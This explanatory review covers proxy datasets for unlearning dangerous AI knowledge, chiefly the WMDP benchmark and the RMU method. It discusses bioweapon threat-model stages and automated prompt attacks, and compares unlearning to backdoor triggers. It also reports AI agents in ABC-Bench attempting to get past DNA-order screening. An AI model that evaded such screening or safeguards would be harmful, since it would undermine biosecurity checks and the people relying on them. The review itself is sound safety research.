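# Datasets that stand in for dangerous AI capabilities and behaviours in unlearning, localization and ablation

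## How a dangerous capability or behaviour is turned into a dataset

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In the process it acquires knowledge and habits that nobody chose individually, and some of these worry people, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or a tendency to deceive. Researchers have several ways of trying to remove such a capability or behaviour from a model, to find where the model holds it, or to switch it off. All of these methods work on examples. Someone has to supply exam questions, scientific papers, flagged documents or pairs of honest and dishonest answers, because a training algorithm can't simply be given an instruction like "forget how to make bioweapons".

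The target is the capability or behaviour that people want to remove from a model, and a proxy dataset is the set of examples used in its place. A method can succeed on the proxy dataset and still leave part of the target in the model, or damage something related that is useful.

### What each method does, and the data it needs

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. It needs a forget set (examples the model should lose) and a retain set (examples on which the model should stay as it was). Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, write the usual objective as

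$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}[\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(x;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The left-hand term pushes the model away from the forget examples, for instance by running training in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting them. The right-hand term is ordinary training on the retain examples, meant to preserve the rest of what the model has learned. Ideally, the result would behave like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. In principle the retain set is all the remaining training data, but using all of it is rarely practical, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) substitutes text on neighbouring subjects plus some general text, which makes the retain set a proxy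 like the forget set.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of "unlearning". One is to remove the influence of particular training data, for which retraining without that data is the "gold standard". The other is to suppress certain outputs. Most methods for language models only suppress outputs, so the information may still be in the parameters.

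In data filtering, developers remove chosen documents before training, so the model never learns from them. Training collections are far too large for people to read, so developers need a rule or a classifier to pick the documents, based on labelled examples of what to drop and what to keep. Most people who use a model have no say in this step. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a public set of exam questions on weapons-related knowledge, warns that someone can put the missing information back by training the finished model on it.

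Localization means finding, or deciding in advance, which parts of a model hold a piece of knowledge or a behaviour. To find the parts, researchers run the model on examples of the target and measure which internal units contribute most to its output. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from privacy research in which Wu and colleagues traced the neurons that contributed most when a model produced private information. This requires texts containing private information. To decide in advance, developers need labels on the training data so that they can steer the labelled part towards chosen parameters.

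Ablation switches off a part of the model or a direction in its activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, and a direction is a particular pattern across those numbers. Wu and colleagues used ablation to stop the model from producing the private details, by masking the activations of the neurons they had found. An ablation depends on the data used to locate the part or direction. Researchers also need further examples to check what the model can no longer do, and whether it kept the abilities it should have.

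A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. Probing does not change the model. It requires examples with and without the property, often as contrast pairs, which are matched examples that should differ only in that property. If the dishonest answers in the pairs are also longer, the probe may learn to detect length.

### From a worry to a score

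If the worry is that a chatbot will help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, specialists begin with a threat model, which describes who might attempt this and at which steps help would matter: choosing an agent, finding its design, building it, and testing it. These steps suggest topics. Somebody collects examples for each topic, and a person or a program labels them as dangerous or harmless. Researchers then use the labelled examples to apply an intervention such as unlearning, and score the result, usually by the share of test questions the model still answers correctly. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% on four-choice questions.

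Researchers settle much of what the worry means early in this chain, often without writing it down. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows measurement theory from the social sciences to separate four levels: the background concept (everything people might mean by a term), an explicit definition, the instruments (questions, labelling rules, classifiers) and the measurements. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher would choose the groups, list patterns such as likening a group to an animal, and count how often each occurs. With the definition written down, someone who knows the subject but not the software might notice that the list leaves out common slurs. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the instrument measures.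 A folder of "dangerous" papers with no explanation of why those papers were chosen would be an example.

Bogen and colleagues are more pessimistic and see no obvious way to translate an open-ended aim, such as removing "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", into a task an algorithm can carry out. Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They expect that the specification of the target will need several rounds of adjustment as people discover new ways a harmful capability can appear.

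### Why use a proxy at all

Unlearning began with privacy, a problem that hardly needs a stand-in dataset. European law gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether those records could also be removed from a trained model. The records themselves are what the model should forget, and anyone with access to the training data can list them. Barez and colleagues still consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning for this reason.

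A complete and accurate forget set for weapons knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues used questions about closely related knowledge instead. Expert time also limits such datasets, and their questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

The main obstacle with behaviours is labelling them. Questions about a virus have an answer key, but there is no universally accepted one for deception because people disagree about whether it requires intent, a false belief in the listener, or only a false statement. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts in general lack directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. Researchers therefore use a substitute they can label, such as the answers a model gives after being instructed to lie.

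### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists use tests as stand-ins. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the primary source on the idea, argues that the question of construct validity arises whenever neither a single outcome nor a fixed list of items fully defines the quality being tested.

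They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety, because the scores might reflect academic ambition instead. A correlation with friends' ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety explanation, and a lack of correlation with career aims would count against ambition. The case for a test therefore rests on a pattern of results, including a lack of correlation where none is expected.

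A proxy can also turn out better than the measure that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people originally trusted because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and which they now trust over touch.

AI benchmarks do not routinely get this kind of scrutiny. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, a common problem among alignment benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking items that were already available. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy,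 so it is a poor test of how well a model handles large numbers.

### Three gaps between the dataset and the target

*The dataset misses part of the target.* A test has the equivalent fault when it is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it should measure, which Messick (1995) calls construct underrepresentation in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. A forget set can be too narrow in several ways. Outsiders usually cannot see what a model trained on, so the set they write may not match what the model memorized. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this forget-set misalignment. Xu and colleagues distinguish a "real" forget set, made of passages that occur word for word in the training data, from an "ideal" one that adds paraphrases and logical consequences. Even including every paraphrase may not be enough if the model can work a fact out from others it keeps, and *Making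 LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticizes common benchmarks for not checking this. Barez and colleagues extend the worry to capabilities, which can arise from combinations of individually harmless knowledge even if no single training document contains them.

How much this matters depends on whether unlearning spreads beyond its examples. Li and colleagues want it to, because they aim to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using limited samples. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) cites earlier work in which a small subset of a forget set could replace the whole set. This is weaker evidence about parts of the target that nobody thought to include, because the subset came from a forget set that had already been drawn up.

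*The dataset includes harmless material.* Messick calls the equivalent fault in a test construct-irrelevant variance, as when poor readers who know the science lose marks because a science test is full of difficult prose. When a forget set has this fault, the model loses things people wanted to keep. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted images would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove an absurd amount of harmless material. Dual-use knowledge is harder still, because the same paragraph on a software vulnerability helps both the attacker and the person fixing it, and no label on the paragraph can separate those uses. Barez and colleagues add that a model without the paragraph may fail to recognise and avoid the vulnerability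 in its own work.

*The test set comes from the same source as the forget set, so it has the same gaps.* If the same people draw both sets from the same sources, whatever they overlooked is missing from both, and the score cannot reveal it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains that agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something shows reliability, meaning that the measurement repeats, while validity needs agreement between very different ways. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals that the paper discusses, hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as either measure did with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured on the wheel and hunger measured in an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48, which suggests that the wheel results depended to a large extent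 on the apparatus rather than the drive.

Unlearning research relies heavily on similar methods. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% judged success by separate sets of "forget" and "retain" questions. (They use "forget set" to mean the test questions, a common usage that adds to the confusion.) Some benchmarks name a topic to forget without specifying the data to forget, so the test questions define the target in practice. Thaker and colleagues also found papers that reported success on the same test set they had trained on, although the benchmark provided a separate one.

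### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a model knows exactly 100 dangerous facts and correctly answers a four-choice question about each. The forget set covers 60 of them. Unlearning reduces the model's accuracy on those 60 to chance and has no effect on the other 40.

The model scores 25% on a test drawn from the 60 facts, which looks like complete removal. It scores 55% on a test of all 100, because $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 100 = 55$. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses at the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so 55% corresponds to $k = 0.4$, or 40 facts still known.

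If the unlearning spreads and also removes half of the 40 uncovered facts, the score on the full test falls to 40%. The score on the test drawn from the 60 covered facts is 25% whether or not the unlearning spreads, so that test can't show whether a narrow forget set was good enough.

If 20 harmless facts that a nursing student needs were added to the forget set, the scores on both tests would stay the same, because neither test includes nursing questions. A retain test made of history and geography questions wouldn't detect the loss of those facts either. Only a retain test with questions close to the forget set would detect it.

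We can calculate the 55% here because the example lists all 100 facts. Nobody has such a list for a real target. The nearest substitute is a test that other people write from other sources, preferably in another format, but it can't reveal omissions that its writers also made.

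## Weapons knowledge as 3,668 multiple-choice questions

The best-known dataset for measuring weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers use it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and to check whether unlearning has removed that knowledge. Most of the evidence on how well it serves either purpose concerns the biology questions.

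### From threat models to questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together academics and technical consultants to write the questions. They developed a threat model for each field and matched topics to its steps. In biology, the step of coming up with a weapon covers the history of bioweapons and published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent. The building step includes reverse genetics, which means reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The chemistry questions run from procuring materials to deploying a weapon, and the cybersecurity questions follow an attack from reconnaissance to what the intruder does once inside.

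The questions are spread very unevenly across the steps. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 1,242 deal with finding vulnerabilities and preparing ways to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage of most attacks. Only 20 deal with reconnaissance. About 880 require the model to interpret code or network data, so a cybersecurity score depends heavily on a skill that defenders use every day.

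The questions test knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of a hazard, rather than the hazard itself. Research on enhanced pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses. In chemistry, questions on a single topic can range from harmless to sensitive, so the writers chose neighbours, meaning questions close to the boundary. A question can cover one component of a cyberweapon, such as the payload or the trigger, without describing the whole weapon. The writers also preferred offensive to defensive knowledge, because unlearning biosafety procedures would make a model less useful to legitimate users.

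At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team dropped any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged the sensitivity of every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls.

Some harmless questions still got into the first release, which had 4,157 questions in total. In April 2024, Li and colleagues removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions with "insufficient dual-use potential", a problem that people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out.

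The screening also leaves the public test incomplete by design, because it removes questions where the danger is greatest. For instance, the team added nothing about releasing a pathogen beyond what the historical questions contain. The test therefore works as a proxy only if hazardous knowledge is correlated with the less hazardous knowledge around it.

### What a low or a high score means

Li and colleagues interpret a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They don't think a high score necessarily means a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 82.2% on the biology part. On this interpretation, that score leaves open whether GPT-4 could help with misuse.

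Li and colleagues give another reason to accept the claim about high scores. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorized the relevant sentence without understanding the subject.

The claim about low scores matters more for safety but is harder to defend. It assumes that a model can't know the hazardous material without also knowing the material around it. This is plausible for a model that learned its biology from ordinary text, where the two tend to occur together, but less so after unlearning, because someone has deliberately lowered the score and it may no longer reflect how much hazardous material the model knows. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that using WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

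A low score also reflects only what the model has stored. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with biothreat material filtered out, then tested them on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. These models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot with a search tool might therefore help with something it never learned, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could run the same search without the chatbot.

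### The 122 withheld questions

While preparing the biology part, Li and colleagues identified 122 questions that were too sensitive to publish, and they used these to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. If they are, a model should score about the same on both sets. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after applying RMU, their own unlearning method. Its score on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its score on the withheld questions was similar to its public score both times.

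This is evidence for the proxy, because it counts against the worry that removing the most sensitive questions left a set that measures something else. It also shows that unlearning affected more than the published questions, since otherwise the model would have kept its higher score on the withheld ones.

However, the same people wrote both sets from the same threat models and in the same format, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms the agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. For example, if the writers tended to phrase right answers in a certain way, that would affect both scores. RMU may also have trained on the sources of both sets, because the forget set included the papers behind the public biology questions, and the withheld questions came from the same writing process.

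The check was also small. It covered one model and one unlearning method, and there was no equivalent for cybersecurity or chemistry. With 122 questions, a score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way, so scores described as "similar" could still differ moderately. Outsiders can't repeat the check because the questions are private. They are also still exam questions, so they don't show whether a model that fails them would also fail to help someone in practice.

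### Right answers without the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on the biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. Random guessing scores 25%. The rule probably works because question writers add details and qualifications to make the right answer strictly correct, and put less work into the wrong ones. A model that guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer would have to know 28% of the answers to get the same score.

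They then showed three language models the four answers without the question. The models picked the right answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. Memorization probably doesn't explain the highest score, because that model's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before anyone outside the project could have posted the questions online. All three models were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing.

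The first repaired version leaves out those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The published figures imply that the same three models would get 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions right from the answer options alone, so most of the shortcut is gone, at least for these models. But the removal probably also lowers the score of a model that does know the biology, because some of the removed questions may have had answers that were recognisable without the question simply because the underlying fact is well known.

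The second version hides the options from the model. A program gives it the question and calculates how probable the model considers each of the four answers as a continuation:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the answer $a$, and $|a|$ is the answer's length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by length, every extra word would lower the total, giving short answers an advantage. The options never appear together in the model's input, so the model can't choose one for standing out from the others. This scoring method doesn't work for questions that refer to the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 such questions, leaving 1,076.

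They compared several open models of similar size on all three versions (scores in per cent):

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions, guessable ones removed | 1,076 questions, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Unfiltered 6.9B model by O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

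Every model loses 8 to 10 points on the first repaired version and 16 to 26 on the second. The models' ranking also changes. Gemma-3 is 8 points ahead of the unfiltered model on the original test but level with it when the options are hidden, and Tulu-3 overtakes Llama 3.1. Hiding the options also makes the task harder for a model that would recognise the right answer but not produce it, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

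Shortcuts make a high score on the original test even weaker evidence of danger. They also make very low scores odd, because a model that knew none of the biology but was otherwise intact should still guess better than chance. One of the filtered models, about the size of Zephyr-7B, scored 39.9% on the full set, while Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after unlearning. The comparison is rough because these are different models, but it suggests that RMU disrupted how Zephyr-7B handles such questions as well as, or instead of, removing facts.

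### From written answers to laboratory work

A common objection to testing knowledge is that the real obstacles to making a biological weapon are obtaining materials and equipment. Li and colleagues replied in 2024 that automation and outsourcing might shrink those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. At the time, there was little data on how much a knowledgeable model helps someone working in a laboratory.

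Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model reverse genetics, one of WMDP's biology topics. The trial assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

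The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

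The participants' records suggest some reasons for the gap between written tests and laboratory results. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents for the assembly task, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn manual techniques best by watching them. Also, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, so some may have got less help than the models could give.

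The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, whose predictions came to 12% and 27%. Given the trial's results, a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices is unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

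The result supports the view that a high WMDP score doesn't prove a model is dangerous. It is much less informative about low scores, because nobody in the trial used a model that lacked the knowledge. Still, both groups could look things up, and Li and colleagues say that their questions on the building stage mostly cover things a low-skilled person could readily find online. If novices can find the same facts online, removing them from a model may hinder novices less than the drop in its score suggests.

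Results are very different for tests done entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (an odds ratio of 4.16). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a newer set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Test takers have to select every correct statement from a list, so shortcuts like choosing the longest answer wouldn't help much. Only ten people did the written problems, but the effect is large, and the models overlapped with those in the laboratory trial. This suggests that the results differ mostly because of what participants had to do. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether these gains carry over to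 laboratory work.

Other new tests require a model to produce something usable instead of choosing an answer. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote code to operate laboratory robots, designed DNA fragments for assembly, and tried to get past the screening of DNA orders. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks, though they were weaker where novel reasoning was required. These tasks are digital, but an agent that can program a laboratory robot could take over some of the manual work that the novices struggled with, which is the development Li and colleagues had in mind in 2024.

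According to METR, companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger because models did worse than experts, but that argument no longer works now that models do better than experts on most of them. Laboratory trials could help rule out danger instead, and at $1.9 million this one cost less than some benchmarks, but companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check what the results of quicker tests mean. A WMDP score is now very little help in judging whether a capable, unaltered model is dangerous. Low scores come mainly from models changed or trained specifically to lack this knowledge, and a low score is the weakest evidence of safety when the model was changed by unlearning.

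## Unlearning trained on the papers behind the questions

Li and colleagues released the WMDP questions with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Its training data for biology included the papers behind the questions. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, and experiments in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* use the same kind of data.

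### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer takes in a list of numbers, changes it and passes it to the next. RMU trains the model so that dangerous text produces unusable numbers at one fairly early layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

Before training starts, the method makes a frozen copy of the model for reference. It also draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 scaled to length 1, and keeps it fixed from then on. At each step it takes text from the forget set and text from the retain set. The forget loss is

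$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations of the model being trained, at the chosen layer, for token $t$; $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the forget passage $x_f$; and $c$ sets the size of the fixed target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The loss is the squared distance between the activations and this target, averaged over the passage. Lowering it moves the activations for every token towards the target.

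The retain loss has the same form, but its target is whatever the frozen copy computes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

It penalizes any change in how the model represents the retain text. Training minimizes the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

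where a larger $\alpha$ protects the retain text more strongly. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues settled on layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. For the larger Yi-34B they settled on layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$, so the settings need a fresh search for each model.

The direction of the random vector doesn't matter. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a "novice-like" direction, as if to give the model a beginner's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked equally well. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of certain texts without replacing its expert knowledge with anything.

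Neither loss singles out dangerous facts, because the sentences containing them aren't marked and the name of a mutation gets the same target as the word "the". *Forget What Comes Next* describes this as collapsing all forget-set representations to a single point, and proposes a method that removes only the information they carry about the next token. Words like "the" also occur in the retain set, where their activations must stay the same. RMU can therefore satisfy both losses only by relying on whatever distinguishes the two kinds of text, so the choice of datasets largely determines what the model loses.

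### Where the two datasets came from

The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firmware extraction" and "evading detection". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive instructions, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 9. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

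RMU's training deliberately excludes the test questions, whereas *EvoMU* (2026) uses the benchmark's biology questions both as the forget set and to measure forgetting. RMU's test is better, because a drop in score at least shows that the effect carries over from research papers to test questions. It still isn't independent, because the questions and the forget set share sources.

Li and colleagues first collected general biology papers for the retain set, leaving out the forget papers and anything that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, instead because RMU worked better with it. Their explanation is that text too similar to the forget set would teach the model the removed material again. The disadvantage is that general Wikipedia text contains very little that distinguishes dangerous virology from ordinary virology.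 Li and colleagues concede that with this retain set RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

The unused biology papers did serve as a check. On Yi-34B, activations for the forget papers grew enormously after about 200 training steps, while activations for the general biology papers stayed close to the original model's. So RMU did not disrupt all biology text, even though the retain set gave biology no special protection. The result is weaker evidence that RMU spares harmless text that shares vocabulary with the forget set, because the keyword filter had removed most such text from the check.

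### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. These are the scores for Zephyr-7B, in per cent:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
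| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

This was a clear advance at the time. The best of three earlier methods on the biology questions only lowered the score to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 points. The unchanged chemistry score is also a good sign, since it means RMU had not simply broken the model's ability to answer questions in the WMDP format.

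The one-point loss on MMLU is misleading, though, because MMLU averages over many subjects unrelated to viruses. Guessing would score 25%, and RMU eliminated about 84% of the model's margin over guessing on the hazardous biology questions, 11% on college biology and 97% on ordinary virology. The virology questions are introductory, yet RMU reduced performance on them at least as thoroughly as on the material it was meant to remove. Yi-34B's virology score also fell to about chance, from 57.2% to 22.3%, while Mixtral's fell less, from 50.0% to 34.3%.

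A developer who wanted a model for medical students would probably not accept this. But one should expect it, because the forget set is full of virology and hardly anything in the retain set counteracts that.

### Removed or obscured

An unlearned model might still hold the knowledge without showing it in its answers. To check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned model's activations at every layer to pick the right answer to WMDP questions, using half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the information.

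They also tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. On the original Yi-34B, it extracted answers to one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt in under 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two prompts are too few to reliably test the unlearned model's resistance to the attack.

Yet the same paper says that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". RMU's design supports this, because it leaves the parameters of every later layer unchanged and so can't have erased anything those layers hold. RMU also trains the activations to look much the same for any text that resembles the forget set. A probe that reads those activations may therefore fail because noise drowns out the signal, while much of the underlying knowledge remains. Recovery after retraining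 also suggests that the knowledge was obfuscated. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this recovery to RMU changing mainly the dominant directions in the activations, where later training easily reverses the change.

### Thirty papers in place of 600

If RMU removed knowledge paper by paper, a smaller forget set should remove less. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that it hardly does. The standard forget set was already a sample, consisting of the first 600 articles from a collection of about 25,000. Pal and colleagues drew random subsets of those 600, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with each, and averaged the results over five draws (scores in per cent):

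| Forget set | Passes through the data | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| All 600 articles | 1 | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| Random 10% (60 articles) | 10 | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| Random 5% (30 articles) | 20 | 28.0 | 56.7 |

Training on 30 articles worked as well as training on 600, though general knowledge fell by slightly under one further point. Even 1%, or six articles, was enough after more than 70 passes. The small subsets don't have this effect with the usual single pass. But 20 passes over 30 articles is the same amount of training as one pass over 600. RMU seems to require a certain number of steps on the right kind of text, and it makes little difference whether the text is new.

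The result also held outside biology, for the cybersecurity data and for passages from Harry Potter and news articles. It held for another unlearning method besides RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget text. Choosing the articles by more sophisticated criteria worked little or no better than picking them at random.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether unlearning on a small subset produces a different kind of model from unlearning on the full set. They blended the parameters of a model unlearned on a subset with those of a model unlearned on the full set, and the blends scored about the same as either model. An automated attack on the prompts recovered 19 to 21 points of accuracy from the models unlearned on subsets, about as much as the 22 points it recovered from the model unlearned on the full set.

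They then reduced the data further by asking OpenAI's o1 model to pick out every word in the articles related to chemistry, biology or disease, and deleting all the other words. They ran RMU for 300 passes on the remaining keywords, which form no sentences and so state no facts. This still produced most, though not quite all, of the drop in the biology score. The request to o1 did not mention weapons, so the keywords would include ordinary medical vocabulary. One forget passage that Pal and colleagues print is about the bacteria that doctors find in urine cultures.

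### Redundant papers or telltale words

Pal and colleagues suggest the articles are redundant. They expect the effect would be much smaller if the forget examples were independent of one another. If so, the finding is mostly good news, because a small forget set can replace a large one.

The articles probably don't repeat the same facts, since thirty randomly chosen papers can't contain the answers to most of the biology questions. They could easily share a subject and a vocabulary with the other 570, though. If that is the only redundancy, RMU must be responding to the subject or the vocabulary, which points to the more worrying interpretation that the model has learned to malfunction when certain words appear.

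Thaker and colleagues had already tested this with a small change to MMLU. They replaced one wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget papers, and left out questions where it might have been correct. The change should make a question easier if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B generally improved. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing, even though most of the questions had nothing to do with viruses.

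*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. The forget loss trains the model to link words from the forget set to the random target, and any of those words can then set off the disruption in a harmless question. As this explanation predicts, RMU models did worse on the altered questions when $c$ was larger. In the same test, methods like NPO lost on average about twice as much accuracy as RMU and its variants. Adding random noise to the retain targets during training recovered about a third of the accuracy RMU had lost.

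Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that unlearning can depend on particular words, in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They had a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, using questions that named Challenger. They then asked ten harmless questions that also contained the word, such as which American carmaker produces the muscle car called Challenger. The model unlearned with RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When "challenger" was in lower case, it gave plausible answers again, including "Dodge" for the car. Peleg and colleagues call this a token-level filter.

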